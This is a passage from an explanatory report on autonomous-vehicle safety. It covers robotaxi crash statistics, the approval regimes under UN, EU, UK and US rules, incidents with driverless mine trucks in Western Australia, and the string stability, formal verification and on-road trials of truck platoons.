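The record also combines many versions of the software. At 4 million miles a week, a fleet takes about 16 months to cover 275 million miles, and Waymo issued software recalls in June and November 2026. Waymo argues that researchers have long pooled different versions of technologies such as automatic braking, and that splitting the data would make each result less certain. Pooling is reasonable for judging the programme as a whole, but it doesn't show that a new update is safe. Waymo itself relies on its safety case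 for that.

Crash statistics for driverless taxis leave out some harm. A crash counts only if something touches the taxi, so if a cyclist swerves to avoid one and hits a wall, the crash is not counted. Waymo applies this rule because police data on human drivers are counted the same way. This makes the comparison fair, but both totals omit such injuries. The statistics also omit near misses and delays to ambulances. If a taxi drives past a school bus while children are getting off, that appears in the crash record only if the taxi hits one of them. Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

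### Four routes to approval

The main legal routes differ in who makes the decision and how precisely the law describes good driving.

| Route | Who decides | Standard of driving |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | An approval authority in one country, whose decision other members accept | At least that of a competent and careful human driver |
| EU type approval | A national approval authority | No unreasonable risk to passengers or other road users |
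| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The government, which authorises vehicles and licenses operators | At least that of careful and competent human drivers |
| US self-certification | The manufacturer, though NHTSA can force a recall | No federal standard for driving behaviour yet |

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum adopted identical rules under two treaties. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that under one, a 1958 agreement with 62 parties, a car approved in one country can go on sale in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the other, a 1998 agreement with no such mutual recognition. The secretary of the working party behind the rules expected them to take effect in January 2027, but UN News reported that they would do so about a month after the vote.

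The rules cover cars that let the driver look away as well as cars without a driver. According to Gardner's *UN Automated Driving Regulation* (2026), a manufacturer must provide a system for managing safety over the car's whole life, a safety case, results from simulation, track and road tests, and reports on incidents after release. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that the rules depend more on these than on tests with a fixed pass mark.

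They therefore leave much of how a car should treat pedestrians to be judged by comparison with a careful driver. Under the proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, each manufacturer explains how it applies that comparison, and no method counts as better than another. UN Regulation 157 could offer precise driver models because it dealt with only a few motorway situations. City driving is too varied for that, so two companies can measure their cars against quite different drivers and both gain approval.

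The UN texts are more specific on a few points. The draft required a car to stay where it was after a collision until a road safety agent directed it to move. Under that rule, Cruise's taxi in San Francisco would have had to stay where it was instead of pulling over with the woman underneath. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents car makers in the United States, objected that help can take a long time to arrive in some places. British proposals for the guidance, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises, list instructions that officials may give a car, such as to pull over, give way or avoid a road. They may give these through lights, sirens, spoken messages or written signs.

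The EU has had its own approval procedure since 2022 and amended it in March 2026. A manufacturer has to document that the car poses no unreasonable risk, and the car has to pass tests. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) includes a test of whether the car avoids road users who block the lane, but many of its other scenarios concern lane changes, vehicles ahead and parking. The ETSC, a European road-safety organisation, criticised the draft for concentrating on other vehicles and covering pedestrians and cyclists too little. In a city, pedestrians' safety may therefore depend more on the manufacturer's documentation than on the tests.

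Britain adds rules about who is responsible. The Scottish Law Commission and its English counterpart, whose joint report led to the Act, distinguished three roles: the company that answers for how the car drives, a person on board who can take over but is not driving, and a licensed operator for journeys with no such person. The standard of careful and competent driving is stricter than Waymo's benchmark, which includes drunk and distracted drivers. It also covers ordinary good practice, such as the Highway Code's advice that drivers should give way to people waiting at a zebra crossing. In July 2026, Gardner noted that the government still had to write the detailed regulations.

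In the United States, by contrast, federal standards must be objective so that manufacturers can certify their own vehicles, and they cover equipment such as brakes and lights. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported the UN rules, but argues that "competent and careful" provides no measurable baseline and that a rule against causing collisions is impossible to meet in full. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), a country in the 1998 agreement is expected to start adopting the rules at home, in whole or in part, or explain why it cannot.

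NHTSA is working on its own rules for driving behaviour. It plans to define "behavioral competencies", which might include stopping for a school bus, each with a test. It aims to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Anyone could check the result of such a test, an advantage over a safety case that runs to hundreds of pages. But a company could tune its software to pass the tests, and they may not cover hazards such as a child running out from behind a van. Meanwhile, NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 on voluntary guidance about safety cases, roadworks and emergency crews. It has also proposed dropping the requirement for a brake pedal in cars that no person will drive.

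### When two companies' driverless cars meet

None of the four approval routes appears to set a separate requirement for encounters between different companies' driverless cars. The EU's tests of following and cutting in, for example, are the same whether a human or another company's software is driving the other car.

Mutual recognition makes this gap more important. Cars A and B in the opening braking example each passed a test against a reference car and then collided with each other. Under the UN rules, Japan could approve one and Germany the other, and they might first meet in Sweden, where nobody has to test them again. Neither company's safety case would reveal the problem, because neither company knows how hard the other's car brakes.

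Comparing a driverless car with a careful human driver does not help much in assessing how driverless cars interact with each other. Two human drivers who meet in a narrow street settle who goes first with a wave or a flash of the headlights. Two driverless cars may both wait, start after the same delay and stop again, blocking the street even though each behaves as a careful driver would.

Waymo's record contains very little evidence about encounters between two driverless cars, because these are still rare. If 1% of the cars in a city are driverless, one in 10,000 random encounters between two cars involves two driverless ones. If the share rises to 20%, one in 25 does, which is 400 times as many. CTV News cites a count of 8,000 robotaxis in China and the United States in 2025, and a forecast of between 700,000 and three million worldwide by 2035.

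Japan has proposed a lamp that shows when a car is driving itself. According to GlobalAutoRegs, about 70% of people surveyed in four countries want to be able to tell when a car is doing so. The lamp would also let another car's software choose the right response model, but only if its developers knew what to expect from the car displaying the lamp. Regulators could require companies to exchange simulated versions of their software, so that each could test its own software against the others' without seeing their code. They could also set common limits on braking and a common rule for who goes first. Both would be far easier to agree on while the fleets are small.

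## Self-driving trucks in mines

A mining company can come close to making everyone in its mine follow the same rules for meeting a driverless vehicle, because it designs the roads, decides who may drive on them and equips every vehicle. It can also keep people on foot away from the trucks. Nobody can enforce such rules on everyone who uses a public road.

Most self-driving mine trucks carry ore and waste rock out of open pits. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) counts 1,070 of these trucks worldwide in 2022, including 706 in Australia. Western Australia's mine safety regulator publishes short summaries of incidents, so the state has an unusually detailed public record of what goes wrong.

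### How a driverless haulage site works

A central traffic system decides which truck may use which piece of road. A trip works roughly like this:

1. A controller or the planning software gives the truck a destination, such as a position beside an excavator.
2. The traffic system reserves a stretch of road ahead of the truck, called its *permission line*, and extends it as the truck advances.
3. Every staffed vehicle in the area carries a unit that reports its position by radio. The system draws a safety "bubble" around that position.
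4. If a bubble touches the permission line, the truck brakes.
5. A screen in each staffed vehicle shows the driver where the trucks are and where they are about to go.

The trucks also have sensors, such as laser scanners, that detect obstacles. One traffic system can in principle control trucks of different makes, which would avoid the problem of driverless cars from different companies meeting without a shared system to coordinate them. ProcessOnline's *Autonomous mine meets safety metrics* (2023) describes a system designed to do this at Roy Hill, an iron ore mine.

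The response model assumes that other driverless trucks stay within their permission lines, and that staffed vehicles have working positioning units and drivers who keep clear. In October 2018, a worker restarted a stopped truck by hand and drove it up a ramp into the path of a driverless one. The restarted truck was not yet broadcasting its position, and the driver had no indication of this in the cab. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues note that every component worked as intended. They recommend risk analysis methods that cover dangerous interactions as well as broken parts.

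Mines keep people on foot out of the area while the trucks are running. Like the fence around a robot arm, this removes the need to predict what a pedestrian will do, but the boundary has to be reliable. An electronic boundary depends on the data people enter. In May 2018, a driverless drill rig crossed a line of cones into an area where people were working because someone had updated its boundary incorrectly. Workers noticed and called the control room, which stopped the rig about 15 metres from a staffed drill.

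### The water cart at Jimblebar

On the night of 16 August 2014, a driverless truck and a staffed water cart collided in an open pit. Canadian Mining Journal's *SAFETY* identifies the site as BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine, though WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* does not name it.

A controller directed a self-driving truck to turn right at an intersection and loop round to an excavator. The intersection existed in the control system, but nobody had marked it on the ground or announced its use. The driver of an oncoming water cart did not know that the truck would turn, and tried too late to swerve or brake. The truck detected the cart, but at about 40 km/h it could not stop before they collided. The cart's driver had minor injuries.

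If we assume the truck needs one second to respond and brakes at 2.5 m/s², it takes 36 metres to stop from 40 km/h. A cart approaching at the same speed, with the same stopping distance, needs another 36 metres. Both would have to recognise the conflict while still 72 metres apart. On an unmarked road, the driver could learn of the turn only from the screen.

The cart had a screen, but the regulator found that the driver was not fully aware of the truck's intended path. Other drivers have had similar trouble. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues examined 53 incident summaries from January 2010 to May 2021. In the most common type, with 18 cases, a staffed vehicle entered a truck's permission line, and seven of these cases ended in a collision. One driver was zooming out to find a truck's permission line as both vehicles reached the intersection. Another was looking at a screen mounted between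 the front seats. A screen can therefore make a driver less aware of the road even when it shows the right information. A fair test would have drivers use the screen at night while approaching a busy intersection.

Better braking doesn't solve the whole problem, because drivers may rely on it. In January 2018, a light vehicle drove through an intersection less than 10 metres from a self-driving truck that had braked for it. The driver had failed to give way, and did not stop, make a mayday call or report the incident. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues suspect that the driver trusted the truck to stop. The same behaviour could be fatal on a slippery road.

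For encounters of this type, Western Australia's code of practice, the Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), calls for access control, radio protocols, traffic rules and training with a documented assessment. It also suggests separate roads for light vehicles. The hazards it lists include failure to turn a virtual intersection into a physical one, a failure that occurred at Jimblebar. The Canadian Mining Journal presents the code as a response to the collision, but the code took 18 months to develop, so work on it must have begun before the collision.

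### Two collisions without a driver

In early 2019, driverless trucks collided with each other at two mines in Western Australia. Nobody was hurt in either collision.

The first happened on 11 February at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine. According to a press report that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues quote, a reversing truck stopped when it lost its wi-fi connection. When the connection returned, the truck's laser scanner detected a parked truck behind it. The truck stayed still at first, but then reversed into the parked truck. *Not so autonomous* reports that Fortescue's chief executive denied any failure of the autonomous system. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues think there was some failure involving communications, and this seems hard to dispute if the press report has the sequence of events right.

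On 16 March, an empty truck at Jimblebar slid on a wet road into the path of a loaded one. The regulator's director of mines safety told the trade publication ATN that the trucks were travelling at about 14 and 27 km/h when they collided. BHP had not slowed its fleet because the storm came suddenly. The regulator issued an improvement notice requiring adequate controls while it investigated.

Ten of the 53 summaries describe trucks that lost their grip on wet roads. In one case from 2017, the ramp was wet because of too much watering, which mines do to keep dust down. The truck was descending a 7-degree slope at 47 km/h when its rear wheels began to slide. On a downhill slope of angle $\theta$, with friction coefficient $\mu$, the hardest possible braking is

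$$b = g\,(\mu\cos\theta - \sin\theta)$$

With an assumed $\mu$ of 0.6 on a dry road, this gives a braking rate of 4.6 m/s², and the truck needs 18 metres to stop from 47 km/h, ignoring its reaction time. If water halves $\mu$ to 0.3, the braking rate falls to 1.7 m/s² and the distance rises to 49 metres. On level ground the distance would only double, but on the ramp the truck uses much of the remaining grip to counter gravity. It would have to travel at 29 km/h to stop in 18 metres on the wet ramp. Below a $\mu$ of about 0.12 it could not stop at all, so a mine needs a rule for suspending haulage as well as a speed limit for wet roads.

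A person or an automatic system also has to apply the limit in time. ISO 17757, the international standard for driverless machines in mining and earth-moving, does not specify which. Its first edition, ISO (2017), allowed either to adjust speeds and close areas. Controllers cannot sense road conditions directly and rely on people in the pit to report them. One controller said in an interview that a colleague typically looks after 25 trucks, and a researcher saw controllers go up to six hours without a break. The collision was between machines, but preventing it depended on a busy controller hearing about the rain. It would be safer to slow the whole fleet automatically as soon as one truck's wheels slip.

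### When a stopped truck starts again

Stopping after a loss of communications is a sensible fallback, but the truck at Christmas Creek collided after the connection returned. Australia's Mining Monthly reports a similar accident in Queensland, in which a truck reversed into a staffed excavator after communications returned. Queensland's inspectorate asked mines to review how they restart after an outage.

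In December 2019, two workers in Western Australia narrowly escaped injury. DMIRS's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), from the state's mining department, gives this sequence:

1. A communications trailer failed and two driverless trucks stopped.
2. Staff believed that the trucks had lost their connection and could not resume, so they sent two workers to drive them away.
3. The trucks were in fact still connected. They had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost communications, and the system was holding a safety bubble around them.
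4. As the workers were about to board, someone deactivated the last of those vehicles and its bubble disappeared.
5. The trucks sounded their horns twice and drove forward. One worker got into the cab and took control, while the other moved out of the way.

The trucks were in "exception mode", which ends automatically once the obstacle has gone. This is efficient when only trucks are involved, but unsafe for a person who assumes that a stationary truck is switched off. The workers had not checked the lights that show the mode, and the trucks did not detect the workers. DMIRS asked mines to define the states in which people may approach a truck and to make those states recognisable from outside the truck.

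The current edition of the standard, ISO (2019), requires that after an emergency stop of the whole fleet, a person must act before a truck can move again. It also requires trucks to indicate when they are in "approach mode", in which they cannot move unless someone on board intervenes. A truck in that mode would not have moved. Testers should therefore restore the connection as well as cut it, at many points in a truck's work cycle, and check that nothing moves towards a dummy beside the truck.

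Software updates can introduce new faults of this type. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report that mines put considerable effort into testing updates, partly because manufacturers tell them little about what has changed. The code recommends approval before any change, a log of all changes and an acceptance test afterwards.

### Who has to show that the trucks are safe

ISO 17757 requires a documented risk assessment and a way to stop every machine from a safe distance. Each truck must also be able to brake to a stop using its own equipment, without relying on the radio network.

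The manufacturer has to test the brakes in autonomous mode. The measurement starts when the brake system receives an electronic command, so the result leaves out the time the sensors and software take to detect an obstacle. A claim about stopping distance has to include that time. If the software limits a truck to 40 km/h on a slope, the brake test for that slope may use 40 km/h instead of a higher standard speed. This is reasonable, but a software update that raises the limit would invalidate the result.

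The 2019 edition of the ISO standard includes a sample form for showing compliance with each requirement, and ISO confirmed the edition in 2024. Under the Western Australian code, the system's makers should supply test evidence and tell the mine about the remaining risks, but the mining company has to convince the regulator. For a new mine, the company must submit a project management plan that covers the system's limits, how driverless and staffed vehicles interact, and a detailed risk assessment. This plan resembles a safety case, although the code prescribes the headings more than the argument to be made under them. Validation may include an independent audit, but the code does not require one.

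A company may depart from Western Australia's code of practice for autonomous mining if another method is at least as safe, and courts may use the code as evidence of what was reasonably practicable. The department wrote the code for a 1994 mining law, but a government page for businesses, ABLIS's *Safe Mobile Autonomous Mining in Western Australia Code of Practice*, now links it to work health and safety legislation. The code gives much less detail about rain than about paperwork. Mining Technology's *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar hub* notes that it only suggests stopping work in adverse weather. The code lists skidding as a hazard but gives no speed limit or measure of grip.

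The New South Wales Resources Regulator's *Collision of equipment in autonomous function* (2025) sets out what its inspectors will focus on, including collision-avoidance equipment and the separation of people from vehicles.

### How the accident figures compare

According to AMSJ's *Mining giant accelerates automation after fewer accidents*, BHP told investors that Jimblebar had 75% fewer collision incidents than its mines without driverless trucks. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite a Rio Tinto presentation that reported about a tenth as many near misses with driverless trucks. Both companies compared different mines, whose roads, traffic and reporting habits may also differ.

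A comparison within a single mine found a much smaller difference. *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) covers 998 safety incidents at a mine in Western Australia. From the 2014 to the 2018 financial year, staffed trucks averaged 968 incidents per million hours driven and driverless trucks averaged 866, or 11% fewer. Chance could explain this difference, because even with the incidents split evenly between the two types, which would give the most precise comparison, the 95% range would run from about 21% fewer to 1% more.

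Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, who identify the mine as Jimblebar, cite the same study as showing that the overall incident rate fell by more than 90% over four years. Both results can be true if staffed trucks also became safer, as might happen at a new mine. In that case, automation caused only part of the decrease.

Incident rates also miss what is probably the main benefit of driverless trucks, which is that nobody is in the cab when one crashes. In May 2018, a driverless truck slid on a wet ramp in Western Australia and rolled onto its cab. Three months later, the driver of a staffed truck lost control on a ramp in the same state and died, according to WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 267*. Each counts as one incident. Pascoe and colleagues found that the most common hazard was driver awareness for staffed trucks and road conditions for driverless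 ones, so automation changes the causes of accidents as well as the number of people exposed to them. Injuries per million tonnes hauled, including injuries to maintenance and recovery crews, would be a better measure.

### Why a mine's record does not apply to a city

Burton (2019), in *Australian miner Fortescue says two driverless trucks involved in low-speed incident*, reports that Fortescue's trucks had safely covered more than 24.7 million kilometres. The mine kept pedestrians out, so hardly any of that distance can have involved them. It is therefore very weak evidence of how well the trucks detect pedestrians.

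Suppose a truck's sensors miss one person in 100. If one person a month strays into the driverless area, the trucks will miss someone about once every eight years, and the mine's safety record may look perfect. The taxi fleet in the pedestrian-crossing example encounters people 200,000 times a day, so with the same sensors it would miss 2,000 people a day.

Several other protections used in mines do not exist in cities. Drivers who share city roads with self-driving cars have no positioning unit, no screen showing where each car has permission to go, and no training in how the cars behave. A mine can also close a ramp after heavy rain or stop every truck at once and lose mainly production, whereas if a taxi company stops all its self-driving cars in a city, some of them will block ambulances.

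A safety record from one mine may not apply to the next, since trucks that have worked only on dry roads with gentle slopes have not shown that they can handle a steep ramp in a storm. Lessons about how accidents happen apply more widely. For example, the Jimblebar truck followed a digital map that did not match the markings on the ground, and a driverless taxi's map can be wrong in the same way at roadworks.

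## Vehicles that drive in close formation

In *platooning*, two or more vehicles follow each other so closely that a human driver could not brake in time. The followers meet less air resistance, which saves fuel, and more vehicles fit on the road. A mine's traffic system, by contrast, keeps driverless trucks apart by reserving a stretch of road for each one.

Each follower uses radar or a laser sensor to measure the speed of the vehicle in front and the distance to it. It also receives radio messages about the speed, braking and acceleration of vehicles ahead. Radar can detect braking only once the vehicle in front has begun to slow, but that vehicle can send a message as soon as its brakes receive the command.

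A person often drives the first vehicle, and each of the others may have a supervisor. But at 30 m/s a vehicle covers a 15-metre gap in half a second, so even an alert supervisor cannot make up for a failure of the automatic braking. The interaction between a vehicle and the one following it is therefore machine-machine. Under its response model, the vehicle in front sends correct messages on time and does not brake harder than the follower can.

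### How a small disturbance grows

When the first vehicle in a line slows slightly, the second slows a moment later. If each vehicle slows a little more than the one ahead, a small dip in speed at the front can become hard braking at the back. A line of vehicles is *string stable* if a disturbance does not grow as it passes down the line.

Engineers check this with the transfer function $H$ between neighbours. For an oscillation of frequency $\omega$, its magnitude is the size of the oscillation in one vehicle divided by its size in the vehicle ahead. The condition for string stability is

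$$|H(j\omega)| \le 1 \quad \text{for every } \omega$$

Darbha, Konduri and Pagilla (2018), in *Benefits of V2V Communication for Autonomous and Connected Vehicles*, apply this condition to a common controller that keeps a constant time gap $h$, so the distance grows with speed. The controller commands the acceleration

$$u = k_v\,(v_f - v) + k_p\,(g - d - hv)$$

where $v$ is the vehicle's speed, $v_f$ the speed of the vehicle in front, $g$ the distance between them and $d$ a small distance that remains at standstill. The constants $k_v$ and $k_p$ determine how strongly the vehicle reacts to a difference in speed and to an error in distance. The engine and brakes follow the command with a lag $\tau$, which gives

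$$H(s) = \frac{k_p + k_v s}{k_p + (k_v + h k_p)\,s + s^2 + \tau s^3}$$

No choice of $k_v$ and $k_p$ satisfies the condition unless $h \ge 2\tau$. For a truck with a lag of 0.5 seconds, the time gap must be at least 1 second, which is 30 metres at 30 m/s. Darbha and colleagues note that trucks save no noticeable fuel at that distance.

Suppose $k_v$ is 1 per second and $k_p$ is 0.2 per second squared. With a gap of 1 second, no oscillation grows. With a gap of 0.6 seconds, a variation in speed that repeats about every 11 seconds grows by 8% from each truck to the next and more than doubles over ten trucks.

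The limit of $2\tau$ rests on several assumptions:

- All the vehicles are identical and respond in proportion to their commands.
- The lag is never longer than $\tau$.
- The sensors measure distance and speed without error or delay.
- Each vehicle reacts only to the one directly ahead.

A string-stable platoon can still crash in an emergency stop, because the brakes reach their limit and the second part of the first assumption no longer holds.

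### What radio messages make possible

Darbha and colleagues calculate how far the gap can shrink if vehicles also use data they receive by radio. These are the results for a lag of 0.5 seconds at 30 m/s, leaving out the standstill distance:

| Data about the vehicles ahead | Shortest time gap | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Position and speed of one vehicle, from the follower's own sensors | $2\tau$ | 30 m |
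| The same, plus that vehicle's acceleration | $\tau$ | 15 m |
| Position and speed of three vehicles | $\tau$ | 15 m |
| Position, speed and acceleration of three vehicles | $\tau/2$ | 7.5 m |

The two results that use acceleration are limits that a real controller can approach but not reach. They also assume that messages arrive instantly. *Benefits of V2V communication in connected and autonomous vehicles* (2024) derives a minimum gap that depends on the message delay.

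A platoon that keeps the same distance at every speed would be even shorter, but every vehicle would then need data from the leader. In a long platoon, that puts a heavy load on the radio link.

### What happened on the road

Many ordinary cars already have *adaptive cruise control*, which follows the car ahead using only the car's own sensors. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles. They had each car follow another through a series of speed changes and fitted a mathematical model to its response. All seven cars amplified disturbances at both the shortest and longest gap settings.

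The researchers then put seven cars of the same model in a line behind a lead car and had the lead car slow from 50 to 44 mph. By the last car, the 6 mph dip had grown to 25 mph. That car's speed fell below the minimum for its cruise control, which switched off and left the driver in control. The fitted model had predicted a dip of only 21 mph, so the simulations may understate the problem.

On average, the dip in speed grew by about 23% from one car to the next. In a test with only two cars, a 6 mph dip would have grown to about 7.4 mph, which would not look very dangerous. Cars that were approved individually can therefore be unstable as a group, and a regulator who tests only pairs may not notice.

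Longer gaps alone would not have solved this. For very slow disturbances, string stability requires

$$h\,(2k_v + k_p h) \ge 2$$

even if the brakes and sensors have no delay at all. The values that Gunter and colleagues fitted give less than 0.9 for every car and setting, including gaps of about 2 seconds. The cars react too gently to differences in speed, probably because gentle reactions are more comfortable.

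An earlier study of one electric car, *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019), found that moderately long lines of cars could still damp some disturbances. Human drivers also cause traffic jams by amplifying disturbances, and neither study compared the cars with them. However, *Stability Issues in Adaptive Cruise Control System and Traffic Implication* (Donà, Mattas and colleagues, 2024) still describes string instability at short gaps as a safety threat.

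A radio link kept braking from growing stronger down a line of cars in a test by Milanés, Shladover and colleagues (2014), reported in *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control in Real Traffic Situations*. They drove four identical Infiniti cars on a public highway, first with the factory cruise control at a gap of 1.1 seconds and then with a radio-linked controller at 0.6 seconds. When the first car braked at 0.1 g, the fourth braked at 0.3 g under the factory system but at less than 0.1 g with the radio link, despite the shorter gap.

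The test did not cover emergencies, because the radio-linked controller could command no more than 0.28 g. Hardly any messages were lost, and the researchers left the effect of lost messages for others to study.

### Different brakes and different makers

In an emergency stop, the brakes matter more than string stability, as they did for the two approved cars in the opening braking example. If two trucks are travelling at 30 m/s, 15 metres apart, and the first brakes at 6 m/s², it stops in 75 metres. If the second brakes at only 5 m/s², it needs 90 metres, which uses up the whole gap. If its brakes also come on 0.1 seconds later, it hits the first truck at about 5.5 m/s (20 km/h).

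The platoon can put the truck with the weakest brakes in front, so that each follower can brake at least as hard as the vehicle ahead. A truck that joins in the middle may upset this order. Alternatively, the platoon can limit every truck to the weakest truck's braking rate, but then the leader needs 90 metres to stop instead of 75 and has to keep further from the traffic ahead. Both options need reliable data on each truck's braking ability, which changes with the load, the tyres and the weather.

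Mixed brands are easier to approve if each vehicle uses only its own sensors. The growth of a disturbance along the line is then the product of the individual transfer functions, so if each one stays at or below 1, any combination is string stable. Vehicles that also use radio depend on a shared message format. The Infiniti cars used the target speed of the car in front, while the controllers in the table use measured acceleration, and a car built for one cannot safely follow a car that sends the other.

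At a 2011 competition in the Netherlands, nine different vehicles from European research institutions tried to form a platoon in two lanes. According to Milanés and colleagues, the competition showed that unreliable communication was one of the main problems to solve before the technology could go into production.

### Checking the decisions to join and leave

Platoon software also decides when a vehicle may join or leave. Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, verified a program that makes these decisions. To join in the middle of a platoon, a vehicle goes through these steps:

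1. It asks the leader for a place in front of a particular vehicle.
2. The leader orders that vehicle to open its gap to about 17 metres, and then sends the joining vehicle its agreement.
3. The driver of the joining vehicle changes lane by hand, and the software takes over the speed.
4. Once the vehicle is less than 20 metres from the one ahead, the software takes over the steering and reports to the leader.
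5. The leader orders the vehicle behind to close up to the normal gap of about 5 metres.

The researchers used *model checking*, in which a computer explores every state that a program or model can reach. They checked the actual decision-making code, which is written in a language that explicitly represents a vehicle's goals and beliefs. They proved, for example, that a vehicle never starts to change lane unless it believes that the leader has agreed.

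This check covered every combination of incoming messages and sensor reports for a single vehicle's program, and took about 12 hours. It could not handle timing and was not feasible for a whole platoon, so the researchers built a second, simpler model of a leader and three followers, with a clock for each manoeuvre. Engineers supplied the durations, such as 15 to 25 seconds for a lane change. A different model checker took less than 3 seconds to show that joining takes 50 to 90 seconds and leaving takes 30 to 50.

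Kamali and colleagues also proved that the two sets of results can be combined. In the first check, messages and manoeuvres could take any length of time. If the program behaves correctly under those conditions, it also behaves correctly when the durations are limited, as they are in reality.

The researchers did not verify the controllers that keep the distance and steer, leaving those to control theory. They tested the complete system in a driving simulator and on small outdoor rovers. *Formal Verification of Platoon Control Strategies* (2018) applies formal methods to such controllers, and the hybrid-system proofs developed for ACAS X suit the same kind of problem.

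A more serious omission is the handling of late or missing messages. The program needs one procedure for keeping the platoon safe during a short interruption and another for dissolving it after a long one. When the researchers added these procedures, the model checker could no longer verify anything, so they left both out of the verified code, and the proof covers only platoons whose messages arrive on time.

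### Lost and false messages

At 30 m/s, a follower needs 3 metres more gap for every tenth of a second it brakes later than the vehicle in front. If the radio link fails just before an emergency stop, the follower has to detect the braking by radar. If this takes 0.3 seconds longer, the delay uses up 9 of the 15 metres in the example.

Each vehicle in a platoon should send messages at fixed intervals so that the others can detect a lost link before an emergency. A follower that misses several messages in a row should switch to radar alone and widen its gap from 15 to at least 30 metres. Testers can block the radio at different speeds and during braking, and measure how close the vehicles come. *Safe and Operationally Efficient Longitudinal Control of Autonomous Truck Platoons* (2025) cites platoon tests of 5G radio with a gap of 10 metres at speeds up to 90 km/h, which is 0.4 seconds at the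 highest speed.

False messages may be worse, because the follower has no obvious reason to open its gap. Take a controller with $k_p$ of 0.2 that adds 0.9 times the reported acceleration of the vehicle in front to its own command. This allows a gap of about 16 metres. If a faulty sensor or an attacker makes the reported acceleration too high by 2 m/s², the follower keeps accelerating until the error in distance cancels the false report. That happens when it is

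$$\frac{0.9 \times 2}{0.2} = 9 \text{ metres}$$

too close.

Digital signatures can stop a stranger from sending messages in a truck's name, but a truck with a faulty sensor will still sign false data. The following truck therefore also has to compare the messages with its own radar readings. If the truck ahead reports that it is accelerating but the radar shows no change in its speed, the following truck should ignore the reports and drop back.

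The proof by Kamali and colleagues does not protect against a forged agreement. A vehicle that receives one treats it as the leader's and changes lane without violating the verified property.

### When a driver cuts in

Other drivers do not know about the radio link and may take the gap for an opening, especially near an exit. The car that cuts in sends no messages, so the gap that was safe behind a linked truck is now too short. A fallback to a longer gap can work like this:

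1. The follower's radar measures a much shorter distance than the linked truck's reported position implies.
2. The software treats the new car as the vehicle ahead and stops relying on the linked truck's braking data.
3. It slows until the gap is long enough for radar alone, at least $2\tau$.
4. It informs the vehicles behind, which now follow the leader of a separate platoon.
5. When the car leaves, the follower closes up gradually and restores the link.

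Milanés and colleagues tested a similar manoeuvre with a gap setting of 1.1 seconds. A car cut in and reduced the gap to 0.42 seconds. The follower braked at about 0.2 g, restored the 1.1-second gap within a few seconds, and closed up again after the car left.

When a car cuts in ahead of a truck, a shorter gap puts the truck in more danger. If a car 4.5 metres long enters the middle of an 18-metre gap, the truck is less than 7 metres behind it. If the truck then slows to 2 m/s below the car's speed, it needs about 12 seconds to widen that distance to 30 metres. Suppose the truck can brake at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.3 seconds. For at least the first five of those 12 seconds, it could not stop in time if the car braked at 8 m/s². Slowing more sharply shortens this period but causes a larger disturbance to the vehicles behind.

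The assurer therefore needs to know both how often drivers cut in and whether the fallback works. Ohio's *Rural ADS Final Report*, which covers an earlier truck deployment, includes cut-ins among its performance measures. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that platooning in that deployment switched off automatically if a vehicle drove between the two trucks.

### Trials in Ohio and Indiana

In April 2025, two trucks from the haulage company EASE Logistics began platooning on Interstate 70 between Columbus and Indianapolis while carrying customers' freight. According to the Ohio Department of Transportation's release *Ohio and Indiana Deploy Partially Automated Trucks on I-70*, the second truck steered, accelerated and braked by itself on parts of the route, and slowed or stopped if anything came between the trucks. Both trucks had a driver at the wheel and a purple light that showed police when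 the trucks were linked.

Arminas (2025), in *Platooning with Ease on the I-70*, reports that the team first drove the route without automation to find places where GPS failed, then tested with empty trailers, and finally with full ones. Four drivers each had more than 250 hours of training.

By July, the trucks had covered more than 2,700 miles in platooning mode and made nearly 50 deliveries, according to DriveOhio (2025), the state's transport technology office. This is useful practice but very little evidence of safety. Even if there were no dangerous failures in that distance, the team could only be 95% confident that they happen less than once every 900 miles.

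### Why platoons are still rare

The savings from the Ohio trial help to explain why few companies use platoons. Bremer and Failla report in *Driving Change* that the trucks averaged 8.88 miles per gallon while platooning and 7.86 otherwise. They platooned for almost half of each trip. On the 356-mile round trip, that saves about 2.6 gallons per truck, or roughly $10 if diesel costs $4 a gallon. The true saving may be smaller, because the trucks probably platooned on stretches where they would have used the least fuel anyway. To get this saving, the company has to send two trucks the same way at the same time, and it still pays both drivers.

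Long platoons also suit few roads. *Improving Compatibility of Truck Platooning With Existing Infrastructure* (2026) warns that they are a major hazard on two-lane roads, where drivers overtake in the oncoming lane. Three 20-metre trucks with gaps of 15 metres form a line 90 metres long. A driver going 5 m/s faster than the trucks needs 14 more seconds in the oncoming lane to pass all three than to pass one.

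Driverless trucks could save much more, because they need no driver and no partner truck. Arminas reports that the developer Aurora began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in 2025. In October 2026, Ohio's automation test was nearing its end, according to The Blade's *With automation test drawing to close, ODOT looks to trucking’s future* (2026). Heavy Duty Trucking's *Einride Driverless Electric Trucks Begin Daily Freight Operations in Ohio* (2026) reports that EASE was using two driverless trucks without cabs that month to carry freight between its own sites in Ohio.

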